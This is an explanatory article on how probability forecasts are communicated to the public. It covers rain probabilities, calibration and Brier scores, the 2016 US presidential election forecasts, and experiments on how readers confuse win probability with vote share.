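# Communicating probability forecasts to the public: elections, markets, sport, medicine and economics

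## What a probability forecast says and how it is checked

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as rain tomorrow, a candidate's victory or a cancer patient's survival. Meteorologists brought the format to the general public. The US Weather Bureau began a programme of rain probabilities in 1966, according to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)*. Election analysts, sports broadcasters, epidemiologists and central banks later adopted the format. To understand the number, a reader has to know what would count as the event happening and how the forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out.

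Most of the best-known figures come from aggregators, which combine many polls, models or judgements into one forecast. The simplest method is to take an average, as the American site Real Clear Politics does with the latest polls. The news site FiveThirtyEight and The Economist used more elaborate methods for US presidential races. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) describes the information these forecasts usually combine. National polls pick up swings in opinion, and state polls matter because the electoral college, which decides the presidency, is mostly a state-by-state contest. Forecasters add "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the sitting president's approval rating, because these have correlated with past results.

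Combining forecasts helps because each adds some information that the others lack. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, that the gain is larger when the methods are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated. Election polls often have highly correlated errors, which causes much of the difficulty in election forecasting.

### What the number is a probability of

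An event definition states exactly what a probability refers to, which a phrase like "rain tomorrow" leaves vague. The US National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines the event as at least 0.01 inch (about a quarter of a millimetre) falling at a given location during a stated period of one to twelve hours. Changing any part of the definition should change the number. For example, the chance of rain at one house can be 30% while the chance of a shower somewhere in the county is 80%. The American Meteorological Society adds that a figure issued for a county applies at every point in it, and that a forecaster who means another event, such as at least a centimetre of rain, needs to specify it clearly.

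Newspapers and apps seldom print the definition, so readers supply their own. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, found out which ones by stopping 750 people in public places in five cities in the autumn of 2002. The cities had different histories with the format. New York's mass media had carried rain probabilities since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s. Milan had them only on the internet, and the Greek mass media did not report them at all. Respondents imagined hearing that there was a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and then chose the most and the least appropriate of three readings:

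- it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region;
- it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time;
- it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists intend the "days" reading. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, a quarter chose "time" and a few chose "region". In the four European cities, only between a fifth and a third of people chose "days". People there most often chose "time", and they most often marked "days" as the *least* appropriate reading. "A percentage of days is most absurd," said one person in Milan. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several New Yorkers and Berliners said that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. A woman in Athens came close to the intended meaning when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrows.

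Familiarity with probability forecasts explained little of the difference in answers. Respondents in Amsterdam, where the forecasts had been in use for 27 years, did no better than those in cities where they were rare. People who had spent more of their lives with such forecasts chose "days" a bit more often, but the correlation was only 0.2.

The "time" and "region" readings both remove the uncertainty, which is a problem for every kind of forecast. On either reading it will definitely rain, and the only question is where or for how long. A completely dry day then looks like an error, although a 30% forecast allows for seven dry days in ten. The survey found that these misreadings had less effect on behaviour. Asked how high the chance of rain must be before they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, people who chose "days" said 56% on average, those who chose "time" 54% and those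 who chose "region" 51%.

Later surveys found similar confusion, but the most common error was different. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany in January 2017. Only 23% chose the correct interpretation, while 47% chose the area interpretation. So did 21% of 144 experts at the German weather service, whose error is hard to attribute to a lack of schooling. Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues (2015), in *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?*, found that 27% chose "days" in a 2013 street survey in and around the English town of Reading. People under 40 and people with degrees did better.

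The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates how badly people misunderstand rain forecasts. Many people in Reading answered "other" and then restated the forecast, and when Gigerenzer and colleagues asked for free responses, they often heard "a 3 in 10 chance of raining tomorrow", which is not a mistake. The results also depend on which answers are offered. In a 1980 study that Gigerenzer and colleagues set out to extend, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and co-authors questioned 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students. They offered "time" and "area" alongside two carefully worded options, rain at a given point and rain somewhere in the forecast area. Only 3% chose "time" and 3% chose "area", while 56% chose "somewhere" and 39% chose the correct answer, the given point.

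Murphy's team concluded from this that people understand the probability but misunderstand the event. Gigerenzer's team thought the confusion was about the reference class, the set of cases over which someone could count the 30%. This difference reflects a philosophical disagreement. In 1971 Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler had described a 30% forecast as a statement about one unique situation, in which the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. Gigerenzer and colleagues answered that, whatever the forecaster has in mind, anyone checking the forecast has to use a class of days. They proposed adding a sentence saying that at least a trace of rain falls on 3 out of 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction. A forecast can easily state both the event and the class. For a candidate with a 70% chance, the added sentence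 would say that the predicted outcome happens on 7 out of 10 occasions when this forecaster says 70%.

An election forecast needs a clearly defined event, just as a rain forecast does. "Wins" could refer to the national popular vote or to the electoral college, and different candidates can win each in a close race. Gelman and colleagues point out that polls measure how people intend to vote, so a model built on polls forecasts intentions, while the official count also depends on closed polling places, late postal ballots and rejected ones. A model of one named candidate against another also leaves out the possibility that either dies or drops out.

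### From a lead to a win probability

A win probability is the forecast chance that a candidate, party or team wins. Many readers confuse it with vote share, the percentage of votes that a candidate is expected to get. The aggregator calculates the win probability from the expected vote share.

Suppose the forecast share of the two-party vote is 52%. The true result will differ from that by some error, and the usual simplification is that errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a standard deviation σ measured in percentage points. The candidate wins if the result lands above 50. The chance of that is

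P = Φ((expected share − 50) / σ)

where Φ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The bracket is the lead over the winning line, counted in standard deviations. The same 52% gives quite different win probabilities as σ grows:

| σ (points) | Lead in standard deviations | Range for about 95% of outcomes | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 48% to 56% | 84% |
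| 3 | 0.67 | 46% to 58% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 42% to 62% | 66% |

A simulation gives about the same probability by drawing 10,000 results from the bell curve and counting how many exceed 50. With σ at 2 points, about 8,400 will. Aggregators usually simulate because a presidential election is some fifty linked contests and no single formula covers them.

Most journalists would describe the forecast in the table's first row, 52% give or take 4 points, as a race within the margin of error. It also gives odds of better than five to one, and both descriptions are right. The win probability is very sensitive to its inputs. For the 2020 race, Gelman and colleagues assumed that Joe Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote to carry the electoral college. An expected share of 54% with σ at 2 points gave him an 87.5% chance. Lowering his expected share by half a point cut that to about 82%, and raising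 σ to 3 points instead cut it to 77%. Nobody can measure public opinion to a tenth of a point, so they concluded that even the last whole digit of a published win probability carries no real information.

The win probability therefore depends heavily on σ, which has to cover all the ways the forecast can miss. The margin of error printed beside a poll covers only sampling error, the chance variation in who gets picked. For a poll of 1,000 people, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and averaging ten such polls shrinks it to 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula with a 52% share gives a win probability above 99.99%. This is absurdly high for a share only two points above the winning line, and it results from leaving out every other kind of error. Some voters answer polls less often than others, pollsters may weight their samples badly, and people may change their minds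 before election day.

In a study cited by Gelman and colleagues, state polls for presidential, senatorial and governors' races missed the actual results by about twice the stated margin. The polls also tend to miss in the same direction. In 2016, polls in several midwestern states overstated Hillary Clinton's support, in part because they reached too many highly educated voters and did not adjust for it. Averaging does not remove this correlated error. If all polls share an error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each has a separate sampling error of 1.6 points, then averaging ten polls leaves σ at about 2.55 points and averaging a hundred leaves it at 2.51. Both give the candidate on 52% a win probability of about 78 or 79%, so the extra ninety polls barely change the forecast.

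Forecasters cannot measure the size of that shared error from this year's polls, so they estimate it from a small number of past elections and then use judgement. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) describes how The Economist's team changed its 2020 code for the 2024 forecast to allow for more nonsampling error and to estimate more carefully how polling errors are correlated between states.

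### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

A set of forecasts is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Useful forecasts also need sharpness, which is the extent to which they move away from the average towards 0% or 100%. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the standard rule among statisticians, which is to seek the sharpest possible forecasts subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because sharpness depends only on the forecasts and not on what then happens, so anyone can be sharp by saying 0% or 100% every time.

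The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), use a version that adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no event. Two published Brier scores are therefore comparable only if both use the same version.

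Squaring may look arbitrary, but it has a useful consequence. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, so the expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A forecaster who wants to sound decisive and says 90% can expect

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

A forecaster who timidly says 50% gets an expected score of 0.25, the same as one who is overconfident by the same amount. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the general rule that misstating the true probability by some amount adds the square of that amount to the expected score. Here the misstatement is 0.2 in either direction, which adds 0.04. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true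 probability.

In the rainy town described earlier, the weather is settled on two days in three, and the chance of rain on those days is 10%. On the remaining days it is unsettled and the chance is 70%, which makes 30% overall. Three forecasters work in the town.

| Forecaster | Says on settled days | Says on unsettled days | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the average | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
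| Tells the days apart | 10% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Tells them apart, exaggerates | 0% | 90% | 0.15 |

*Calibration in Context* describes how to split such scores into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. The uncertainty is 0.21 for all three forecasters, since they face the same weather. Telling the days apart lowers the score by 0.08. The exaggerator gets the same reduction, but miscalibration adds 0.02. The exaggerator still scores better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster in the first row, so a low Brier score does not prove good calibration. Hoessly lists the belief that it does among misreadings in clinical research.

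Hoessly also explains that even a perfect forecaster usually scores above 0. The second forecaster in the table knows the exact chance of rain every day but still has an expected score of 0.13, because a day with a 70% chance of rain turns out either wet or dry. To score 0, a forecaster would have to say only 0% or 100% and be right every time. Hoessly remarks that such a score in medical data would suggest a mistake. In his simulations, every patient's prediction equaled their true risk. The typical score was 0.167 when risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and 0.054 in a simulated osteoporosis setting, even though the predictions were perfect in both.

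The Brier score depends heavily on how hard the events are to predict, often more than on the forecaster's skill. A perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.09 on events with a 10% risk and 0.16 on events with a 20% risk. That difference of 0.07 is much larger than the 0.01 that misstating a risk by ten percentage points adds to the expected score. An analyst who covers safe seats will often get a better score than a more skilled analyst who covers marginal ones. Brier scores rank forecasters fairly only when they have forecast the same events.

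### One outcome and many

If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may have been poor, but the loss does not show it. Candidates with a 70% chance should lose about three times in ten. A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Even so, people judge forecasts by single results. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) describes this tendency as common even among statisticians and data scientists.

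The score from a single event does not reliably show which forecaster is better either. In the earlier example, the event had a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster said 70% while the other said 90%. If the event happens, the exaggerator scores 0.01 and the honest forecaster 0.09, so the exaggerator gets the better score 70% of the time. The exaggerator is penalized in the other 30% of cases, but it takes a run of events for this to show in the average.

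A single result gives some evidence about a forecast, and it can be stronger evidence against an extreme one. If an event doesn't happen, that outcome was thirty times as likely under a forecast of 70% as under one of 99%, so it is fair to trust the second forecaster much less afterwards. The result doesn't show that 70% was correct, though, because a forecast of 60% or 40% would have fitted it better still.

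A few results do little to show whether forecasts are well calibrated. Gelman and colleagues consider ten independent events, each with a forecast of 70%. The expected success rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so anything between five and nine successes is consistent with good calibration, and only a gross fault would show. Presidential elections happen once every four years, and the states do not provide fifty separate tests each time because their errors are correlated. A proper check therefore needs far more elections than are available.

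Weather forecasts are much easier to check, because forecasters issue new ones every day for many places and the outcomes are known within hours. Someone can gather every occasion on which a service gave a 30% chance of rain and count how many were wet. With 1,000 independent occasions, the standard error falls to about 1.4 percentage points, so rain on 35% of them would reveal a fault that ten occasions could not. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, used 399 weather stations throughout 2024. One forecast a day at each station would come to about 146,000 pairs of forecast and outcome. These would not be independent tests, because neighbouring stations share the same storms, but they would span 366 days of weather. With that much data, the study could compare the sharpness of competing methods and track how it changed with lead time. For forecasts issued at midday, sharpness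 declined as lead time increased.

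## The 2016 US presidential election: forecasts from 71% to 99%

Nate Silver started FiveThirtyEight, which became the best known of the American election forecasting sites, in March 2008. He wrote at first under a pseudonym, had come to politics from baseball forecasting, and named the site after the number of electors in the electoral college. That November his model picked the winner in 49 of the 50 states, a record that still featured in the launch announcement for the 2016 forecast, carried in BroadwayWorld's *Clinton v Trump* (2016). In 2012 it picked all fifty. The New York Times had licensed the blog in 2010, and the sports network ESPN bought it in 2013 and owned it throughout the 2016 campaign. (Its last owner, ABC News, closed it in 2025.)

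By 2016 Silver had several competitors. After he left the Times, the paper built its own model for The Upshot, its data-journalism section (Brookings, *What do the models say about who will win in November?*). The statistician Drew Linzer supplied a model to the liberal site Daily Kos, HuffPost had its own, and Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist, ran the Princeton Election Consortium website.

Silver's reputation rested on how many states he called correctly, which is a weak test. Most states are safe for one party, and a forecaster who gives the winner 51% gets the same credit as one who gives 99%.

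### The numbers on election day

All the main forecasters favoured Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump in the election of 8 November 2016, but their figures changed daily and sometimes hourly.

| Forecaster | Clinton's win probability | When |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | mid to high 60s | 7 November |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71.4% | morning of 8 November |
| The Upshot (New York Times) | 91% or 85% | 8 November, see below |
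| HuffPost | 98.0% | final forecast |
| Princeton Election Consortium | over 99% | headline figure, 8 November |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 93% | "final projections" post, 8 November |

Bernoff's *Nate Silver wasn't wrong* reports that FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* gives 72%, which matches a second version of the site's model. The same paper puts the New York Times forecast at 91% on election morning but elsewhere quotes it at 85%. The 85% figure is probably better for election day. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016), first posted as voters headed to the polls, put the forecast from The Upshot, the Times's data site, at about 85%, and the forecast was at 85% late that afternoon.

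Other forecasts fell in between. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists Trump's chances at 18% from PollSavvy, a site run by a 16-year-old and his statistics teacher, and 8% from Daily Kos, but Linzer recalled the Daily Kos figure as about 12%.

Trump won by 306 electoral votes to 232. According to The Conversation's *US election final results*, he took Florida, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan by 1.2 points or less, and Clinton would have won the presidency if she had carried those four.

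### From polls to a win probability

HuffPost published its method in unusual detail, so it makes a good guide to how such a model works.

Forecasters first combine each state's polls into one estimate of the lead. HuffPost used a Kalman filter, which treats public opinion as a hidden quantity that changes from day to day and each poll as a noisy measurement of it. Wang took the median of recent polls, so that one outlier could not move the estimate far. Silver weighted polls by size, age and the pollster's past accuracy. Where a state had few polls, he used information from similar states, and he added an estimate based on demographics and past votes as though it were one more poll.

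A forecast also depends on which polls it includes. HuffPost left out automated polls that called only landlines, and several of those were among the most accurate. Its forecaster, Natalie Jackson, suspected that their accuracy was luck, because people with landlines tend to be older, more rural and more conservative.

Some models then add economic and historical data. Digital Trends' *If you can't get enough election polling data, Nate Silver has* (2016) describes three versions of FiveThirtyEight's forecast: "polls-only", "polls-plus" with economic and historical data, and a "now-cast" of an election held that day. The extra data made a modest difference. Shenk's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016) gives Trump's chance on 19 October as 14.8% in polls-only and 18.3% in polls-plus. By election day the two versions were a point apart. Linzer's model relied on such data early and on polls later. He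 recalls in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that it gave Clinton only about a 35% chance in May. Her polling raised that to 65% by July and to 96% after the first debate. HuffPost chose to use polls alone.

The next step is to project from today to election day. Wang (2016), in *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?*, gives the economist Brad DeLong's outline of FiveThirtyEight's approach: estimate the current state of the race and its uncertainty, let the race drift at random until the vote, and calculate the chance of reaching 270 electoral votes. HuffPost instead extended each state's recent trend. It assumed that a third of undecided voters would stay at home and that another third might move nationally towards either candidate. It added the remaining third to each state's margin of error.

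HuffPost then simulated the election 10 million times. Each run drew a result for every state, gave the state's electors to the winner and added up the totals. Clinton won at least 270 electors in 9.8 million runs, so HuffPost gave her a 98.0% chance of winning. Wang did not use simulation, because the probabilities for the 56 contests (fifty states, the District of Columbia and five congressional districts) can be combined exactly.

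### Why similar polls gave different odds

The forecasters hardly disagreed about who was ahead or by how much. Quanta Magazine noted on election day that FiveThirtyEight and the Princeton Election Consortium both had Clinton about 3 points up nationally. FiveThirtyEight expected her to win 302 electoral votes and the Consortium 307. Yet FiveThirtyEight gave Trump better than a one-in-four chance, while the Consortium gave him less than one in a hundred. Most of the gap came from how far each forecaster thought the polls could all miss in the same direction.

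Suppose Clinton has an 80% chance in each of three states and loses the election only if she loses all three. If the polling errors in the three states have nothing to do with one another, she loses with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

and her win probability is 99.2%. Now suppose the errors are fully shared, so that whatever makes the polls wrong in one state makes them equally wrong in the others. She then wins all three or loses all three, and her win probability is 80%. If each pair of states has errors with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 95%. No state's own forecast has changed in any of these cases, so counting correct states cannot tell the three forecasters apart.

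BuzzFeed News found a real instance of this. It credited Wang with 46 correct states, more than anyone else it examined, although he was also the most certain that Clinton would win. (The extra state was North Carolina, which Wang's last published map actually gave to Clinton.)

Wang's method makes the role of shared error easy to see, because one number controls it. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*, explained the calculation two days before the vote. He first worked out how far every poll would have to move in the same direction to produce an exact toss-up. He called this distance the Meta-Margin, and it stood at 2.6 points in Clinton's favour. He then assumed a typical size for the polls' shared error, and used a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the normal one (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom) to find the chance that the error would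 wipe out the lead. Putting 2.6 points through that formula with different errors gives:

| Shared error in the lead (points) | Clinton's win probability | Where the error comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 98% to 99% | Wang's setting for the final days |
| 1.1 | 95% | Wang's revised figure, 6 November |
| 2 | 86% | Wang's setting for 2020 |
| 4 | 72% | Wang's later estimate of FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty |
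| 5 | 68% | an error Wang thought had no precedent |

These are errors in the lead. They are twice as large as errors in one candidate's share, because a point that moves from Clinton to Trump changes the lead by two. The last two rows come close to FiveThirtyEight's actual forecast, so Wang's polls combined with Silver's view of polling error would have produced roughly Silver's number.

Wang based his setting on the previous six presidential elections, in which he calculated that the polls' typical shared error was only 0.6 points. But six elections give little evidence of how large a rare miss can be, and Wang called the choice "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". After a reader's question, he decided that 1.1 points was more reasonable, but he didn't change the running calculation because he thought it improper to do so that late. On election day, in *Final Projections 2016*,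 Wang (2016) used the new error with Clinton's lead, which had slipped to 2.2 points, and gave her a 93% chance of winning. The headline figure on the same site stayed above 99%.

HuffPost's forecast was too high because its model made too little allowance for error shared across the polls. It based the size of a possible national polling miss on the uncertainty in its own average of national polls, which leaves out that shared error. A common explanation of the high forecasts is that they treated the states as independent, but HuffPost's simulations linked the states according to how their Democratic vote shares had moved together from 1932 to 2012.

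HuffPost forecast Clinton leads of 6.7 points in Michigan, 6.2 in Wisconsin and 4.5 in Pennsylvania, with 95% intervals of plus or minus 5.5, 4.8 and 3.6 points. None of the intervals included a tie, and Trump won all three states. Because the errors were shared, they were closer to one large miss than three separate ones, but the model gave such a miss very little probability.

The problem grew as the election approached. Jackson's forecast rose from 84% in early October to 98%, even as some polls showed the race tightening. In a 2020 essay for the Center for Politics, she explained that her main source of uncertainty was the number of days left. Wang's allowance for shared error also shrank as the vote approached, from about 3 points. It makes sense to reduce the allowance for voters changing their minds, since they have less time to do so. But a flaw in the polls themselves, such as reaching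 too few voters of one kind, can be just as large on the last day, so the allowance for it should not shrink.

### How the polls missed

The national polls did reasonably well. Langer Research Associates' *Predicting 2016 State Election Results* reports that they missed the margin by about 2 points on average, in line with past elections, and that the substantial errors were in state polls, particularly in the Midwest. Linzer calculated that Trump's margin across all the states was on average 5 points better than his polling averages had indicated.

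Nobody found a single cause for the polling errors. Linzer pointed to undecided and third-party voters, who made up as much as 12% of the electorate going into election day, and to exit polls in which many Trump voters said they had decided late. AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, suspected that some pollsters had assumed the turnout pattern of 2012, though its own tests of how pollsters modelled likely voters showed small and inconsistent effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that Trump supporters had hidden their views, because Trump beat his polls by most in places like West Virginia and North Dakota, where few would have been embarrassed to admit supporting him. Gelman (2016) also recalled a Florida poll from the month before. His team had adjusted it for party registration and found Trump ahead by 1 point, while other analysts' estimates ranged from a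 1-point to a 4-point Clinton lead. He had not taken it too seriously because it was only one poll.

### The complaints against 99% and against 71%

Before the vote, much of the criticism was directed at FiveThirtyEight for being too uncertain. A HuffPost article accused it of tilting towards Trump. Silver replied on Twitter on 5 November that a figure of 98% or 99% was "not defensible based on the empirical evidence", as Washington Monthly (2016) reported. Wang disagreed that Silver favoured Trump but thought that Silver's model was biased against whoever was in front. Quanta Magazine advised readers to discard Silver's and Wang's forecasts as outliers. A day later it wrote that Trump had "made a mockery" of all the modellers, but acknowledged that the result was compatible with Silver's forecast.

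Linzer wrote that his forecast had been wrong, and Jackson did the same in HuffPost that week. She said that it had "gutted" her, regretted her attacks on Silver and conceded that he had been right to warn that the polls could all miss in the same direction. She still thought the structure of her model was sound and blamed the data. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction* is scathing about this defence when Wang and others make it, comparing it to a physicist blaming an electron. The criticism is fair to the forecasters who published 98% and 99%, because allowing for bad polls was part of their job. Jackson reached a similar view in 2020. She had refused to add sources of error that she thought subjective, and she concluded that a forecaster who insists on using only data will underestimate the error.

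The case against 99% doesn't depend on Trump having won. Before any votes were counted, Wang said that changing one input, which he had chosen largely by judgement, could move his figure from 99% to 95%. He thought this hardly mattered, because at 91% or 99% the race was "basically settled" and activists should work on other contests. But the underdog's chance is about one in eleven at 91% and one in a hundred at 99%. In a December post for the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), he admitted that he had set the shared error too low.

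He later overstated how easily he could have fixed it. In an email to The New York Times, which he published on his Princeton Election Consortium site, he wrote that assuming a two-point error would have given Clinton a 68% chance. That result requires a lead of 1.1 points, the figure he gave when introducing the email. His election-day post has a lead of 2.2 points and an error of 1.1, so he seems to have confused the two. With the 2.2-point lead, the formula gives about 82%.

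The complaint that FiveThirtyEight was wrong because Trump won is much weaker, since events given a 29% chance should happen about 29% of the time. The pre-election complaint that its forecast was too timid is also weak, because the forecast implied a shared error of 4 points, about the size of the actual error. Silver's model did not always hedge, either. *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (Simply Statistics, 2016) pointed out that it had given Mitt Romney only a 9% chance in 2012. After the election, Silver said that people "should have been better prepared for it".

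Silver's defenders sometimes claimed too much. The blog Simply Statistics checked 16 results against FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty bands, found 15 inside, and called this exactly what 95% intervals should produce. But because errors are shared between states, 15 out of 16 could easily be luck. BuzzFeed News found that FiveThirtyEight had the best Brier scores across the states, with HuffPost and Daily Kos at the bottom. This supports ranking Silver above his rivals, but his scores were worse than those of any high-profile forecast in 2012. According to Linzer, Silver read the polls as no more favorable to Trump than other forecasters did, but trusted them less.

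Other objections to the 71% are stronger. Wang complained that FiveThirtyEight had published neither its code nor its dozens of parameters, so outsiders could not tell how much of its caution came from data and how much from Silver's judgement. Others can say exactly where Wang and HuffPost went wrong because both were open about their methods. FiveThirtyEight's figure also moved a lot, from 80.6% at the launch in June to about 85% on 19 October, then to the 60s on 7 November. Gelman and colleagues explain that large changes in a win probability should be uncommon, because a good forecaster already allows for likely swings in the polls. Some of the fall followed real news, including the FBI director's letter about Clinton's emails, but a drop of around twenty points in under three weeks suggests that the October figure was too confident.

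*Rethinking probabilistic prediction* also objects that Silver never made clear what readers should take from the number. His wording became stronger as the probability fell. He wrote that Clinton would "probably" win when her forecast chance was about 83% in October, and that she would "most likely" win when it was 72%.

Wang's remedy was to stop leading with probabilities. He thought that Silver had taken an "undeserved shellacking" from people who mistook a 70% probability for a share of the vote, and that they would have understood how close the race was from "a lead of two percentage points, plus or minus two". Jackson went further in 2020, arguing that marketing these forecasts to the general public is at best a disservice and at worst could affect whether people vote.

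## Experiments on win probability, vote share and turnout

After the 2016 election, people apologised to Hillary Clinton for not voting, saying they had thought she didn't need them. She blamed the win probabilities. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), the central study in the debate over whether forecasts reduce turnout, opens with her remark that "the percentages kept being thrown at people".

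Clinton's complaint has two parts, and researchers can test them separately. A win probability might make a race look less close than it is, and people who think a race isn't close might be less likely to vote. Good evidence supports the first part, but the evidence for the second is mixed, and very little of it comes from voters who had looked at a win probability.

### Taking a chance for a share

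Some readers take a 79% chance of winning to mean 79% of the vote. In a quick survey late in the 2016 campaign, Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute asked 171 people what that day's probabilities from FiveThirtyEight and The Upshot meant, and 81% answered correctly. Most of the others thought the numbers were shares of the popular vote, and a few thought they showed how many states each candidate would win (Collins, *One-Fifth of Americans Can’t Understand Election Predictions*).

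Galesic also found that 77% of those who misread the numbers said they would vote, against 87% of those who read them correctly. This is weak evidence that an apparent landslide discourages people from voting. Only about 32 people misread the numbers, so the ten-point gap has a standard error of about eight points. People who struggle with forecasts may also differ in education or interest in politics, which affect turnout too. Galesic said only that misreadings could matter if people who think an election is settled are also less likely to vote.

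### The same forecast as a share and as a chance

Westwood and colleagues tested the effect of the format. They gave 4,151 members of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel a made-up US Senate race in which candidate A agreed with the reader on most policies and was better qualified than candidate B. Each person then read a projection of A's vote share, A's chance of winning, or both. For example, Pew's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* (2018) describes projections that A was expected to win 55% of the vote or had an 87% chance of victory. The researchers varied the vote share at random between 45% and 55%, so the matching win probability ranged from 13% to 87%. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points.

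Participants then estimated A's share of the vote and A's chance of winning. These are the average answers at the top of the range:

| Participants saw | Expected vote share | Judged chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of victory" | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| Answer that fits the forecast | 55% | 87% |

People who saw the vote share estimated it about right but badly underestimated the chance of winning. People who saw the probability overestimated the vote share by almost ten points. They were also more certain of who would win than people who saw the vote share, by 7 points on a 100-point scale, and this difference was larger when their own candidate was ahead.

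Confusing win probability with vote share explains only part of the inflated vote share estimates. Among people who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within a point of it. If the same fraction did so among those shown 87%, everyone else must have expected a vote share of about 62.5% on average. The confusion therefore accounts for about two points of the excess, and the rest comes from people who knew that 87% wasn't a vote share but still expected a lopsided win.

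For comparison, 0.6% of the people who saw only a vote share gave an answer that close to the matching probability. They had never seen that probability, so these matches were coincidences. The mix-up was much rarer among people who saw both numbers (2.1%), probably because seeing the two figures side by side makes it obvious that they measure different things.

More commonly, participants gave the same number for both questions, as 38% did. (17% of all participants answered 50 to both.) Seeing both figures reduced the share who repeated a number only from 40% to 34%. The repeated number was usually nearer to the vote share than to the win probability. Westwood and colleagues concluded that many people think about elections in vote shares by default, even when asked about the chance of winning. This would also explain why the judged chances in the table are so close to 50%.

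The margin of error did not affect any of the readers' answers. This is a problem for the proposal, made by Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari after 2016, to replace win probabilities with a vote share and a margin of error. Readers need to know the likely error to judge a candidate's chance of winning, and the readers in this experiment ignored the only information they had about it.

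### Whether 55% plus or minus 2 equals 87%

In February 2018, the hosts of FiveThirtyEight's politics podcast discussed an early version of the study and asked how a 55% share with a 2-point margin could be equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. Messing (2018), in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper*, took this as an example of how hard people find it to reason about win probabilities and published the calculation, which shows that the question was reasonable.

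The researchers simulated 20 polls of 1,000 people each. The polls' results had a standard deviation of 4.48 points. To get the margin of error, they divided that by the square root of 20, which gives 1.00, and multiplied by 2.09 for a 95% interval. The answer is plus or minus 2.1 points. To get the win probability, they put the undivided 4.48 into the usual formula for turning a lead into a chance:

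Φ((55 − 50) / 4.48) = Φ(1.12) = 87%.

The margin therefore describes the precision of the 20-poll average, while the probability is calculated as if the election result varied as much as a single poll. If 55% plus or minus 2 were a forecast of the result, the standard deviation would be about 1 point, the lead would be five standard deviations and the chance of winning would be above 99.99%. A margin consistent with the 87% probability would have been about plus or minus 9 points.

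The mistake barely affects the main finding, because half of the people who saw a vote share never saw the margin, and the other half gave the same answers. The inflated vote share doesn't depend on the exact conversion either. An expected share of 64.6% would fit an 87% chance only if σ were about 13 points, far more than any serious forecaster would assume. But the mistake weakens the description of the two displays as the same information in different forms. It also makes the vote-share readers look worse, because "55%, plus or minus 2", taken literally, means that A is almost certain to win, and they put the chance at about 60% on average.

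### Tests with real forecasts

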